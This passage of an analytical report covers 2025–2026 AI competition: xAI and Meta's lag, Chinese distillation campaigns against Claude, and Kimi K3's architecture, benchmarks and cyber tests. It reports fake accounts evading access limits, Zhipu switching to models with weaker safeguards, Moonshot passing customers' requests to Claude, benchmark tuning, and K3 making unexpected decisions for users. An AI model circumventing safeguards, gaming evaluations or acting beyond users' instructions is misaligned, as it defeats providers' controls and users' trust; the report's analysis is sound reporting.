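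Llama 4 followed in April 2025 and went badly. Meta released two smaller models while it was still training the largest, Behemoth. A version of one of them came near the top of LM Arena's user votes, but Meta had tuned that version to please voters and didn't release it. LM Arena complained that Meta should have made this clearer. The tuning worked much as the 2023 imitations had, because voters reward a likeable style.

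Meta also used relatively little computing power to train Behemoth. Epoch AI's preliminary estimate is only 1.4 times the figure for Llama 3.1 and about a ninth of the figure for Grok 3. Meta reported about $72 billion in capital spending for 2025 and could have afforded a much larger training run. But much of that money went on chips for other purposes, such as choosing what people see on Facebook and Instagram, so Epoch AI is unsure how much computing power Meta's AI laboratory could use.

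Meta then tried to catch up by spending heavily. In June 2025 it paid about $14 billion for nearly half of Scale AI, a company that supplies training data, and put Scale's chief executive, Alexandr Wang, in charge of the new Meta Superintelligence Labs. Meta's Prometheus data centre grew from 92,000 H100 equivalents in October 2025 to 410,000 in January 2026, and Epoch AI lists it as the world's largest site for a time in February and March and again from late May.

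Meta's new laboratory released its first model, Muse Spark, in April 2026, a year after Llama 4. It was about two months behind the best American models on the Epoch Capabilities Index. The updated version in July scored nine points below Claude Fable 5 and three below Grok 4.5 on the Artificial Analysis index. Meta had recovered but remained behind the leaders, and it no longer released the weights.

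Meta also claims to have become more careful. On 15 September 2026, Zuckerberg wrote that the company had delayed Muse by several months to work on safety and security. He said that Meta hadn't waited for others to do the same, criticizing Amodei's call for the whole industry to slow down. ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026) calls Muse an AI model, but Infobae's *Zuckerberg cree que cada empresa tiene "la responsabilidad para avanzar al ritmo* (2026) calls it Meta's personal AI agent. Infobae is probably right, because Zuckerberg's argument was largely about whether people would trust agents.

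If so, Meta held back a product, but not necessarily the underlying model. Zuckerberg also didn't say what Meta had fixed in the extra months, and a late company has an obvious reason to say it was being careful. Still, several months is a long time in this industry. If he is telling the truth, part of Meta's lateness in 2026 came from caution, and it doesn't belong in the same category as xAI.

### Why neither company kept a lead

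A late start explains little about why neither company held a lasting lead. xAI began in 2023 and had a model at or near the top within two years. Meta did worse than xAI, even though it had been doing AI research for a decade and had a good language model in February 2023.

Computing power explains more, since the three developers that used the most at the end of 2025 have also set nearly all the records. The total seems to matter much more than the size of the final training run. Epoch AI argues that OpenAI used less computing power for GPT-5's final run than for GPT-4.5's. If that and the rough estimates are right, GPT-5's final run used at most an eighth as much as Grok 4's. But Epoch AI also projected that OpenAI would spend about $9 billion on computing for research and development in 2025, some 18 times the estimated cost of training Grok 4. With that budget, OpenAI could try many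 more ideas before choosing which one to scale up.

xAI wasn't making full use of its chips, which counts against this explanation. Axios cites a report that the company was getting only 11% of their potential, though outsiders don't know how much of the shortfall came from a lack of customers and how much from inefficient software. A developer that leases out a whole site probably isn't short of chips for experiments, but xAI may have been short a year earlier, when it was training Grok 4.

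Data and training methods probably held xAI back too. xAI attributes Grok 4.6's five-point gain in five weeks to a longer supplementary training run, a better optimiser (the procedure that adjusts a model's weights) and examples that Grok 4.5 wrote and other models checked. This is xAI's own account, and the company had also moved to newer chips for Grok 4.5, so outsiders can't separate the effects of better data and better hardware.

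Talent and management are the usual explanations for Meta's troubles, and its recovery after it hired Wang and a new team is consistent with them. But the recovery is also consistent with Meta simply having more chips, since the capacity of its Prometheus data centre more than quadrupled in the same months. Because the two changes coincided, their effects can't be separated from Meta's case alone.

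### Whether carelessness helped or hurt

The best argument that carelessness helped xAI is that it let the company release Grok 4 before GPT-5. If xAI had waited until the model card was ready, Grok 4 would have come out almost two weeks after GPT-5 and would never have topped the Epoch Capabilities Index. OpenAI had probably finished much of its work on GPT-5 by the day Grok 4 came out, so xAI may have led only among publicly released models. This suggests that releasing a model before its card is ready can give a developer a month of publicity. It doesn't show that doing so made the model better, and xAI could perhaps have written the card sooner without delaying the release.

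Zuckerberg argues the reverse, that people won't use agents that don't do what they ask, so any laboratory that neglects alignment will fall behind. xAI's empty data centre fits his argument, since the company had few users for its size and its chatbot had praised Hitler. But Grok was also worse than its rivals at coding, which many paying customers wanted, and this could explain the lack of demand just as well. Zuckerberg also uses "alignment" mainly to mean doing what the user wants, and a company can achieve that with very little testing for dangerous abilities.

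The safety grades also don't show whether carelessness helps or hurts a developer, because the three developers with the best grades also had the most computing power. The changes in 2026 are slightly more informative. xAI fell in the Safety Index and Meta rose, yet both gained ground on the leaders. If carelessness were a large advantage or handicap, one should have pulled ahead of the other. But these are only two companies, and the grades depend heavily on what a company publishes.

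## The distillation campaigns reported in 2026

American export controls kept Chinese developers from buying advanced chips as freely as xAI and Meta did. In 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and the US government accused several Chinese companies of partly compensating for this by collecting answers from American models on a huge scale and training their own models on those answers. Most of the evidence comes from the accusers, but it is detailed, and the basic accusation is probably true. Nobody has published a measurement of how much the practice helped.

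### The accusations of February

OpenAI was the first to make an accusation, telling the House Select Committee on China in a memo on 12 February that DeepSeek was making "ongoing efforts to free-ride" on the work of American laboratories (Taipei Times, 2026). Citing an internal review of activity on its platform, OpenAI said that DeepSeek employees had written code to collect the outputs of American models automatically, and that accounts linked to them had got around its access restrictions. The newspaper's report, which came from Bloomberg, doesn't give the number of exchanges, so it is hard to tell whether this was a large operation or a few engineers experimenting.

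The committee's chair, John Moolenaar, said Chinese companies would carry on "just like when they ripped off OpenAI to build DeepSeek". But activity meant to help DeepSeek build its next model is weak evidence about how it built R1.

On 23 February, Anthropic accused three companies, in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), of generating over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. An exchange is one prompt and the model's answer. Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China, so this use broke its regional restrictions as well as its terms of service.

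| Company | Exchanges | Skills targeted | How Anthropic identified the company |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading answers, politically safe replies | Request data that led to specific researchers |
| Moonshot AI | over 3.4 million | Tool use, coding, data analysis, operating a computer, vision | Request data that matched senior employees' public profiles |
| MiniMax | over 13 million | Coding as an agent, tool use | Request data, infrastructure and the company's public product plans |

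Anthropic said it had high confidence in each identification, and that other companies had seen some of the same activity on their platforms. It is well placed to judge because it can see every request, but it hasn't published the underlying records, so outsiders can't verify who was behind the accounts.

MiniMax accounted for nearly four fifths of the exchanges and DeepSeek for about 1%. Nathan Lambert, the open-model researcher, wrote in his newsletter Interconnects that Anthropic listed DeepSeek first because it is the Chinese developer Americans have heard of. He thought a small team at DeepSeek had probably carried out its exchanges without most of the company's employees knowing.

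In some of its requests, DeepSeek asked Claude to grade answers against written criteria. A developer can use such grades as the reward in reinforcement learning, so that its model learns from Claude's judgement without copying Claude's words. This could be useful for tasks like writing, where a program can't check the answer as it did for R1's mathematics. Lambert doubts that DeepSeek used Claude in a live training run, because the company had spread its access over so many accounts.

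### MiniMax's switch within 24 hours

Anthropic says it detected MiniMax's campaign before MiniMax released the model it was training. When Anthropic released a new version of Claude during the campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to the new version within 24 hours.

A day is less than 1% of the five months by which Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 trailed the frontier. If MiniMax's behaviour was typical, followers get a new model's answers almost immediately, so the delay must come later, when they select the useful answers, train on them, test the result and work out whatever they can't learn from the answers. Anthropic didn't name the new Claude model or give a date, so outsiders can't check how long MiniMax then took to turn the model's answers into a product.

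MiniMax still had to wait for the release, because a company can't distil a model it has no access to. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) reports no distillation attempts on Mythos Preview or Mythos 5, which the general public couldn't use.

### How much text 13 million exchanges contain

If each exchange contained 2,000 tokens, MiniMax's 13 million exchanges would give:

13,000,000 × 2,000 = 26,000,000,000 tokens

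Developers pre-train large models on trillions of tokens. Compared with an assumed 15 trillion, 26 billion is less than 0.2%.

The figure of 2,000 tokens per exchange is a guess, and it may be far too low for an agent, which reads files and writes code over many steps. Lambert assumes 10,000 to 25,000. He compares the result with the 20 billion tokens of example answers that he and his colleagues used to fine-tune Ai2's open model, Olmo 3.

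| Tokens per exchange | MiniMax's total | Share of 15 trillion | Multiple of Olmo 3's examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 26 billion | 0.2% | 1.3 |
| 10,000 | 130 billion | 0.9% | 6.5 |
| 25,000 | 325 billion | 2.2% | 16 |

So the amount is tiny for pre-training but large for post-training, even on the lowest assumption. Post-training needs far less text because the model already has its knowledge and mainly has to learn how to use it. The right kind of text is hard to find, though. The web has many finished programs but far fewer records of somebody reading an error message, opening the right file, trying a fix and testing it. An exchange with a good coding agent can show all these steps.

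Small datasets have worked well for this purpose. DeepSeek turned a Qwen model into a strong mathematical reasoner with 800,000 examples, and s1, a university project, used only 1,000. MiniMax's 13 million exchanges are about 16 times DeepSeek's 800,000 examples. Compared with these datasets, even DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges with Claude don't look trivial, although Lambert expected them to have a negligible effect on its next model. He may still be right, because s1 started with a model that had much room to improve at reasoning, and DeepSeek did not.

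### The September advisory

The US government took up the accusation in April. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, said the campaigns let foreign companies release models that seem to match American ones at a fraction of the cost, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026).

On 8 September, the National Security Agency, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency issued a joint advisory naming DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai. According to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks*, the agencies said the six had obtained billions of tokens through millions of requests to Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok. The agencies said the campaigns had begun by late 2024 and thought the Chinese government probably knew about them. The advisory also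 listed the models each company had targeted, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*.

Their strongest claim, as quoted by CyberScoop, was that distillation formed "the core—not merely a supplement" of the companies' development strategy. The token and request counts don't establish this. "Billions of tokens" could mean a few billion, which would be very little for six companies over nearly two years, or hundreds of billions. Even an exact count wouldn't show how much the companies relied on their own research.

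### Anthropic's second report

Two days later, Anthropic accused seven Chinese companies of distillation and gave counts for five of them. The counts cover different periods, so daily averages are a better comparison than totals.

| Company | Exchanges | Period in 2026 | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | over 151 million | May to July | 1.6 million |
| Moonshot AI | over 23 million | May to July | 250,000 |
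| DeepSeek | over 12.1 million | 14 days in July | 860,000 |
| Zhipu AI (Z.ai) | over 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July | 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | over 400,000 | 20 days in March and April | 20,000 |

These add up to about 190 million, more than 11 times February's total. The other two companies were MiniMax and SenseTime. Anthropic said that SenseTime had bought records of other people's conversations with Claude.

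The biggest change was at DeepSeek. At its average rate in July, it would have passed its February count in just over four hours.

The figure for Alibaba is also much higher than the one Anthropic gave in June, when it accused Alibaba of 28.8 million exchanges between 22 April and 5 June, according to Lawfare's *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem*. If that count was complete, Alibaba must have made at least 122 million more by the end of July. Its daily average would have more than tripled, to about 2.2 million, which is plausible because Anthropic puts the peak at nearly 3 million. Alternatively, Anthropic may have later found traffic it had missed.

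Five companies appear on both the agencies' list and Anthropic's. The agencies also list StepFun, and Anthropic also lists Xiaomi and SenseTime. The overlap is weaker confirmation than two independent lists would provide, because Anthropic shares what it finds with the authorities and the agencies may have relied partly on its data.

### What the companies used Claude for

The 190 million exchanges weren't all training examples. Anthropic says that Moonshot secretly passed some customers' requests to Claude and presented Claude's answers as Kimi's. Moonshot did this with almost 300,000 requests over one ten-day period, and it kept at least some of the exchanges for training. Anthropic says DeepSeek did the same to some people using its models through coding tools.

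If this is true, some customers who thought they were judging Kimi or DeepSeek were judging Claude. Tests that run a model from its published weights avoid the problem, but users' impressions and tests through the company's own service may not. Passing on customers' requests was also careless with their data. Anthropic says the requests DeepSeek passed on exposed working passwords for a Russian government database.

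Zhipu used most of its exchanges with Claude to clean up reasoning it had already collected. According to Anthropic, Alibaba trained its Qwen models on Claude's reasoning and also used Claude to help develop its training infrastructure and study model designs. The infrastructure and design work may have helped Alibaba, but it isn't distillation, and many of Anthropic's paying customers use Claude for similar research.

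As in February, the companies mostly targeted coding, tool use and reasoning. Alibaba also targeted long tasks and kernel development, which means writing the low-level code that makes chips run efficiently. That skill would be especially valuable to a company that can't buy enough of the best chips.

Before releasing GLM 5.3, Zhipu tried to copy the hacking skills of Claude Fable, Anthropic's best generally available model. Anthropic says the attempt failed because of Fable's safeguards, so Zhipu's employees turned to another American developer's top model and used the older Claude Opus 4.6 mainly to grade that model's answers. According to Anthropic, they chose these two models because they judged the safeguards to be weaker. If that is right, Anthropic's caution made Fable harder to copy, but Zhipu responded by copying a less careful developer.

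Anthropic and OpenAI also argue that copied models lose the original's safeguards. In the Berkeley study of 2023, imitations did pick up some of ChatGPT's refusals, but they had learned from ordinary conversations, some of which contained refusals. A company that collects only successful coding sessions gives its model no refusals to learn from.

### What Chinese documents show

Some of the best evidence is independent of the accusers. Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese academic papers, patents, company disclosures, job advertisements and government documents, and published its findings in November 2026. The findings, which The Straits Times carried as *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*, describe distillation spreading from academic experiments into ordinary industrial use.

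In a November 2024 paper, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University described selecting about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, which OpenAI had released in preview that September. They translated the answers with GPT-4o mini and built 10,750 examples in two languages to train Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B. They also warned that too much distillation could leave developers dependent on other people's breakthroughs.

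Alibaba's own researchers described using GPT-4 and GPT-4o in April 2025 to write training material in languages other than Chinese for smaller Qwen models. In February 2026, researchers from the same university and Meituan, a food-delivery company, used GPT-4o to write plans for teams of coding agents. GPT-4o was nearly two years old by then, so they were not using a frontier model.

These documents make it very hard to deny that Chinese companies train models on the outputs of American models, because the people who did it described it in published papers. The papers don't confirm the fraudulent accounts or the hundreds of millions of exchanges. Their examples involve thousands of answers, often from old models.

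The documents also give limited support to the idea that Beijing is behind the campaigns. In January, eight government agencies issued a policy package that encouraged distillation for use in manufacturing, but Chinese government documents contain no instruction to companies to distil American models. According to one of Reuters' sources, developers have recently asked the industry ministry how to distinguish ordinary use of a foreign model from organised collection.

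### The replies

The accused companies have said very little to reporters. Fox News' *Top AI firm alleges Chinese labs used 24K fake accounts*, which covered Anthropic's first accusations, reported that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had not replied to the outlet by publication. Internazionale's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026) reported that Alibaba didn't immediately respond to the second set of accusations.

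China's embassy in Washington called the White House's claims "pure slander", PC Gamer reported. After the September advisory, China's commerce ministry called the American claims "groundless and legally unsound", according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026).

Chinese officials were more accommodating in private. At talks in Chengdu in July, they defended distillation as a standard technique and said they were open to acting against theft of intellectual property, a US official told Reuters. They made no firm commitments.

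Distillation is a standard technique, and Anthropic and the American agencies both call it legitimate. Lambert says that using text from any model you don't own is arguably distillation. Academics and small American developers did this for years despite the terms of service, and he says no company took action against any of the small developers. The serious part of the accusation is therefore about the fake accounts, the concealment, the scale of the copying, and its use to build a competing product.

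The accusers also have a lot to gain, because OpenAI and Anthropic charge for their best models while many Chinese rivals give theirs away. A centre at Fudan University notes that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google began sharing information about distillation through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body they had set up with Microsoft to promote safety. The centre describes this as joining forces against Chinese competitors, which is at least partly true.

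Anthropic also has a policy interest, because it supports export controls on chips. People often cite fast Chinese progress as proof that the controls have failed. Anthropic replies, conveniently for its position, that the progress depends "in significant part" on copying American models, and that copying on this scale also needs advanced chips. Lambert thinks that getting access to a forbidden model is much easier than smuggling tens of thousands of chips, so distillation gives a developer a way around the controls. Both could be right, since a company that copies saves some computing power but still has to train its own model.

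### How much distillation helped

An American official told Reuters that Washington regards industrial-scale distillation as the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. An article in Just Security says it is now clear that China's efficiency gains "did not rest on engineering alone", but it bases this on the companies' accusations.

Two people familiar with Chinese developers' work disagreed with the official. They told Reuters that distillation was only one factor alongside better engineering, algorithms, data and model design. They may have wanted to protect the companies' reputations, but DeepSeek's published work on cheaper training supports their claim.

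Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, called the gains "meaningful" and "substantial" in February, but Fox News reported that the company couldn't precisely quantify them. In September, Anthropic said its own research had found that distillation can deliver "significant uplift" with fewer exchanges than the campaigns had collected. It didn't give scores or name the models it had tested, so the claim is impossible to assess.

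Klein says developers increasingly get ahead through reinforcement learning, and that distillation lets a rival extract the results. Lambert replies that a model has to practise on its own attempts to become one of the best. Generating those attempts takes most of the computing power, and another company's model can't generate them. He also points out that a teacher model's answers sometimes make a student model worse, for reasons researchers struggle to predict. He concludes that distillation can meaningfully improve post-training but isn't a crucial factor in what Chinese developers achieve there.

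DeepSeek's experiment with Qwen2.5 gives each of them some support. Training the model on R1's reasoning worked much better than reinforcement learning alone, but the resulting model still performed worse than R1.

Lambert also made his estimate in February, when Anthropic had reported less than a tenth of its September total. The growth since then is some evidence that copying works, because Alibaba probably would not have kept up well over a million exchanges a day if it had gained nothing from them. However, it could have valued Claude's help with research as much as the training data.

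A proper test would compare two copies of the same base model, one trained with Claude's answers and the other without them. Only the accused companies could do this with their real models, and they have no reason to publish the result.

Anthropic doesn't claim in either report that copying made it release a model sooner or hold one back. It responded to the copying by banning accounts and then making Claude's reasoning harder to collect. In April, Toner (2026), a policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, testified to the Senate that American companies' efforts against misuse had met with "mixed success" because they also have to keep their products easy to use.

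## Kimi K3: how much was copied and how much was new

Moonshot AI, one of the companies that Anthropic accused of copying Claude, released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026. K3 became the most capable open-weight model, and within a week the White House said that Moonshot had copied Claude Fable 5 to help build it. Moonshot probably did train K3 on some of Claude's answers. But much of the network's design was Moonshot's own, and Fable came out too late to explain most of what K3 can do.

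### A bigger network with a new design

K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters. The previous largest open-weight model, DeepSeek's V4 Pro, has 1.6 trillion (Willison 2026, *Kimi K3, and what we can still learn from the pelican benchmark*). Size explains a good part of K3's scores. In *On Kimi K3*, the blogger Zvi guesses that K3 is about as big as the larger Claude Opus models could be, and doubts that it does much better in practice than anyone should have expected from a Kimi model of that size.

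Like DeepSeek's V3, K3 is a mixture-of-experts model. For each token, a small network called a router picks 16 of the 896 experts in a layer, and two further experts process every token. K3 therefore uses 104 billion parameters per token, or 3.7% of its total, compared with 5.5% for V3. More experts add capacity for little extra computation, but the router may send too many tokens to a few experts and leave the rest untrained. Moonshot says it avoids this by setting each expert's share of the work directly from the spread of the router's scores.

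Moonshot also changed the network's attention, the part that relates each token to the ones before it. Ordinary attention compares every new token with all the earlier ones, so computation and memory use grow with the length of the text. Kimi Delta Attention (KDA) keeps a fixed-size store and corrects it as the model reads. Suppose the store returns 3 for some item when it should return 5. If the model corrects half the error, the store will return 4 next time. The model also learns how quickly different parts of the store should fade.

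A fixed-size store can't hold every detail of a text that may be a million tokens long. Moonshot AI's model card, *Kimi K3*, reports that 69 of the model's 93 layers use KDA and the other 24 use a version of MLA, the memory-saving form of attention that DeepSeek invented and published. So K3 contains some borrowed work that nobody objects to.

The other main change is attention residuals. In a standard network, each layer adds its output, h, to a running total, and the next layer reads the total:

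x = h₁ + h₂ + … + hₙ

In a deep network, the total can drown out what any one layer contributed. K3 gives the earlier outputs different weights, which add up to 1:

x = α₁h₁ + α₂h₂ + … + αₙhₙ

A late layer can then draw heavily on an early layer and very little on those in between. Raschka, in *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes*, calls this the only changed component not meant to save computation. He adds that DeepSeek V4 also changed this part of the network, but in a different way.

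Moonshot's technical report, *Kimi K3* (2026), claims that all this improved "scaling efficiency" about 2.5 times over Kimi K2, released a year earlier. *Kimi K3 reveals how a giant frontier AI model works* explains scaling efficiency as how much a model improves for a given amount of computing power. By that measure, K2's recipe would need about 2.5 times as much computing power for the same improvement.

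Outsiders can inspect the architecture in the published weights, but they would have to retrain both models to check the 2.5 figure. That figure combines the effects of the new architecture, better training methods and better data, so outsiders can't tell from it how much the architecture contributed. If some of the better data came from Claude, part of the gain was copied too.

### Where K3 led and where it trailed

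K3's clearest win was on WebDev Arena, where two models each build a web page and users vote for the better one. Neurohive's *Kimi K3 Review* gives K3 1,678 points and Fable 5 1,634. With a 44-point lead, K3 should win about 56% of their contests. This lead counts as frontier pushing on a narrow measure, and copying alone is unlikely to have produced it. But voters may have rewarded K3's style, as they did with the tuned version of Llama 4.

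On other tests, K3 mostly came close. These are some of the scores that Moonshot published:

| Test | Kimi K3 | Claude Fable 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Marathon (long programming jobs) | 42.0 | 35.0 | 39.0 |
| BrowseComp (finding facts on the web) | 91.2 | 88.0 | 90.4 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 (command-line tasks) | 88.3 | 88.0 | 88.8 |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 93.5 | 92.6 | 94.1 |
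| DeepSWE (software engineering) | 67.5 | 70.0 | 73.0 |
| OSWorld 2.0 (operating a computer) | 58.3 | 66.1 | 62.6 |
| CritPt (research-level physics) | 23.4 | 28.6 | 32.3 |
| Humanity's Last Exam, without tools | 43.5 | 53.3 | 44.5 |

The model card gives scores for both K3 and Fable 5 on 33 reasoning, coding and agent benchmarks, and K3 scores higher on 13 of them. Compared with Claude Opus 4.8, a weaker Anthropic model, K3 scores higher on 33 out of 35.

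Some of K3's wins over Fable are doubtful, because Anthropic's service sends requests that trigger a safeguard to a weaker model. Moonshot AI acknowledges that this happened on 35% of the SWE-Marathon tasks and may have lowered Fable's score. K3 had no such fallback, and it ran at its highest effort setting on every test. Anthropic's caution may therefore have made its model look worse in comparison with a less cautious rival's.

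Moonshot AI acknowledges in its launch post, *Kimi K3* (2026), that K3 trails Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol overall and has a "noticeable gap in user experience". It also warns that K3 may make unexpected decisions on the user's behalf when instructions are unclear.

Jack Clark called K3's scores exceptionally strong but also found some brittleness, which he seemed to attribute to tuning for benchmarks (Clark 2026, *Import AI 465*). Clark works for Anthropic, a competitor, but Zvi, who doesn't work for one, also thinks the benchmarks modestly overstate K3's ability.

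### The joint cyber evaluation

K3 did much worse at hacking than at programming. The UK's AI Security Institute and its American counterpart, CAISI, jointly tested the model and published the results on 23 July, four days before Moonshot's deadline for releasing the weights.

Their first test was ExploitBench, from Carnegie Mellon University. It gives a model 41 known vulnerabilities in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser, and measures how far the model gets towards a working attack. Early stages include crashing the program. Later ones include reading and writing memory that should be off limits, and the last is arbitrary code execution, which lets an attacker run any program on the victim's machine.

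The second test, "The Last Ones", simulates an attack on a company network with about 20 machines. It has 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Each model starts with access to the network and can use up to 100 million tokens per attempt.

| Measure | Kimi K3 | GLM-5.2 | Leading US models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 32.2% | 24.4% | 76.2% |
| Vulnerabilities taken to arbitrary code execution | 0 of 41 | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 on average |
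| Average step reached in the network attack | 17 of 32 | 11 of 32 | 28.5 of 32 |
| Full network attacks completed | 1 of 10 | – | 6 and 7 of 10 for the best two |

The exact ExploitBench percentages come from The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*, and most of the rest comes from the UK AISI / CAISI (2026) assessment. Zhipu AI's GLM-5.2 was the best open-weight model at hacking until K3 came out.

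One success in ten attempts is too little evidence to say how reliable K3 is, since it is consistent with a true success rate anywhere from under 1% to about 45%. The simulated network also had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so the institutes concluded only that K3 could attack small, weakly defended systems on its own once given access. They also switched off the American models' system-level safeguards to measure their maximum capabilities, so the comparison does not cover the models that *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) describes as "ordinarily served", which would have refused some of these tasks.

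### Whether the uneven scores reveal copying

A model trained on another model's answers should be strong in the areas those answers cover well and weak elsewhere. The Decoder applies this idea to K3, which was good at ordinary programming but poor at exploits. Anthropic's safeguards block advanced hacking requests, so a collection of Claude's answers would contain a lot of ordinary programming and hardly any exploits. The two institutes didn't make this argument themselves.

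The prediction fails on a second test, in biology. GeneBench-Pro, an OpenAI benchmark, measures judgement in long computational biology problems. Fable refused most of the benchmark's requests, so a model copied from Fable should have done badly on it. According to Zvi, K3 beat Claude Opus and GPT-5.5. Moonshot might have copied K3's biology skills from an older Claude or another company's model. But if those skills could have come from any model, the theory no longer predicts where K3 should be weak.

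Moonshot's own table allows another rough check. If K3 were mainly a copy of Fable, its scores should be closer to Fable's than to GPT-5.6 Sol's. Of the 32 reasoning, coding and agent benchmarks with scores for all three models, K3 is closer to Fable on 15 and closer to Sol on 17. In coding, which Anthropic says Moonshot targeted, K3 is closer to Fable on six of the nine benchmarks, but that could easily be chance. Scores are a crude way to detect resemblance between models, so these results rule out only a very strong resemblance to Fable.

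The hacking results also have explanations that don't involve copying:

- Moonshot's models were unremarkable at hacking before Fable existed. CAISI found in 2025 that Kimi K2 Thinking was only a modest improvement on DeepSeek V3.1, particularly in cyber skills and mathematics.
- The leaders had recently improved a lot. When UK AISI estimated how far open-weight models trailed in hacking, it warned that the figure did not predict whether they would match the recent jumps by Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. A model five or six months behind in everything would look especially weak wherever the leaders had just jumped.
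- Moonshot may not have trained for hacking. Its report says that reinforcement learning covered general, agent and coding tasks, which are also what most customers pay for.
- Tuning for benchmarks would have the same effect, since developers tune for the tests they plan to publish. Moonshot's table has no benchmark devoted to hacking.

K3 may not be weak at every kind of security work. Malte Ubl, a software engineer, ran it on DeepSec, a private benchmark, and Zvi reports that it did about as well as GPT-5.5. This is a single informal test, but it makes it less plausible that missing cyber data alone explains K3's weaknesses.

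A better test would be to run ExploitBench on an American model that matches K3 in general ability, probably one from early 2026. If that model also scored about 32%, K3's lag would be enough to explain its result. A far higher score would show that K3 has a specific weakness, but not whether the weakness came from a teacher model that refused or from a developer that didn't try.

### The accusation and the replies

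Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, said on X on 22 July that the government had information that Moonshot had distilled Fable to develop K3, Chiacu reported for Reuters. The Insider's *Белый дом обвинил китайских создателей самой мощной открытой ИИ-модели Kimi K3* also reports his claim that Moonshot had built an internal platform that switched quickly between ways of reaching American models to avoid detection. Kratsios said he had no objection to "legitimate" distillation for making smaller and more efficient models, according to Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026).

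Antena 3's *Ce este „Kimi K3”, noul model chinez de inteligență artificială* reports that Anthropic renewed its accusations after K3's release and that Moonshot denied them. Anthropic later counted 23 million exchanges, but some took place after K3's release and some were customers' requests, so the total doesn't measure the size of K3's training set.

Randy Xian, a Moonshot employee, replied sarcastically that Moonshot must have trained a frontier model in 15 days, since Fable went public on 1 July and K3 launched on 15 July. *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) also quotes AI experts who called the accusation "political" and "reckless". They said that officials hadn't justified it and that nobody holds copyright in a model's output.

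Xian's dates are misleading. Fable 5 was already out by 16 June. *Anthropic’s Fable fiasco leaves the door open for open-source AI* (Gordon, 2026) reported that day that the US government had stopped Anthropic from offering it to non-US nationals. So Moonshot had at least a month between Fable's release and K3's, although it would have needed a way around the restriction for part of that time. A month is long enough to collect answers from Fable and fine-tune a model on them if it has finished pre-training.

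Xian is right about the larger point, though. Moonshot must have settled K3's architecture and done most of its pre-training before anyone outside Anthropic and its testers could use Fable. Fable's answers could have improved K3's post-training, but they couldn't have supplied its architecture or most of its knowledge. Older Claude models had been available longer and could have contributed more, but that isn't the accusation Kratsios made.

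K3 sometimes introduced itself as Claude, which is some evidence of copying. The Insider reported that Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, found that it did so in a significant share of answers. This suggests that Claude's text got into K3's training data, but doesn't show how. The text could have come from ordinary web pages, as OpenAI's text did with DeepSeek's V3.

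Greenblatt also estimated that K3's pre-training was about eight months behind the leaders'. Zvi puts K3 as a whole about six months behind, with its post-training closer to the frontier. Distillation should produce this gap between pre-training and post-training. Zvi concludes that copying from Claude was part of the story but "nothing close to the whole story".

K3's preliminary score on the Epoch Capabilities Index supports him, because it falls exactly on the trend for Chinese models. If copying Fable had transformed K3, the score should have been above the trend. But Chinese developers had been copying American models for well over a year by then, so the trend may include some help from distillation.

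In *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question*, China's Ministry of Commerce flatly denies that Chinese companies distilled American models and argues that distillation is widespread in both countries. What Chinese researchers have published about their own methods supports the second claim better than the first.

### Chips in Thailand

Kratsios also accused Moonshot of acquiring servers with Nvidia's GB300 chips, which the United States bars Chinese companies from buying, and of using others in Thailand, "likely to train its AI models". Trump officials had already been examining whether companies were shipping advanced chips to Chinese subsidiaries abroad, according to The Next Web's *White House accuses Moonshot of distilling Anthropic’s Fable to build Kimi K3*. A company can also avoid smuggling chips into China by using them in someone else's data centre abroad.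 Schwartz's *U.S. Investigates Chinese AI Companies’ Access to Chips Amid Moonshot Accusations* reported that the US Commerce Department was formally investigating Chinese companies' access to such chips by late July.

If Kratsios is right, restricted chips may explain more of K3 than Fable does, because they would have helped with pre-training. K3 might not have needed a huge number. A common rule of thumb allows six operations per active parameter for every token of training text. With an assumed 30 trillion tokens, that gives:

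6 × 104 billion × 30 trillion ≈ 1.9 × 10²⁵ operations

This estimate is slightly below Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4 and about 4% of its estimate for Grok 4. This estimate leaves out post-training and all the experiments. The token count is a guess, but even with twice as many tokens, the estimate would be far below Grok 4's.

Moonshot had few chips to spare. It paused new subscriptions within days of the launch because it couldn't serve everyone who wanted K3.

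### What K3 would help an attacker do

UK AISI and CAISI found that K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting exploits or attacks on a simulated network. Moonshot's launch post lists three limitations, none of which concerns misuse. Zvi found no sign of safeguards for biology.

K3's usefulness to an attacker depends on how it compares with the American models with their safeguards on. A model that reaches step 17 and never refuses may be more useful than one that could reach step 28 but refuses to start. Moonshot's lack of caution matters even if it isn't in the lead, because the leaders' safeguards protect people less once a somewhat weaker model is available without them.

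Publishing the weights made this permanent, as it did with R1. UK AISI calls the misuse risk from increasingly capable open-weight models "persistent and irreversible", according to The Decoder.

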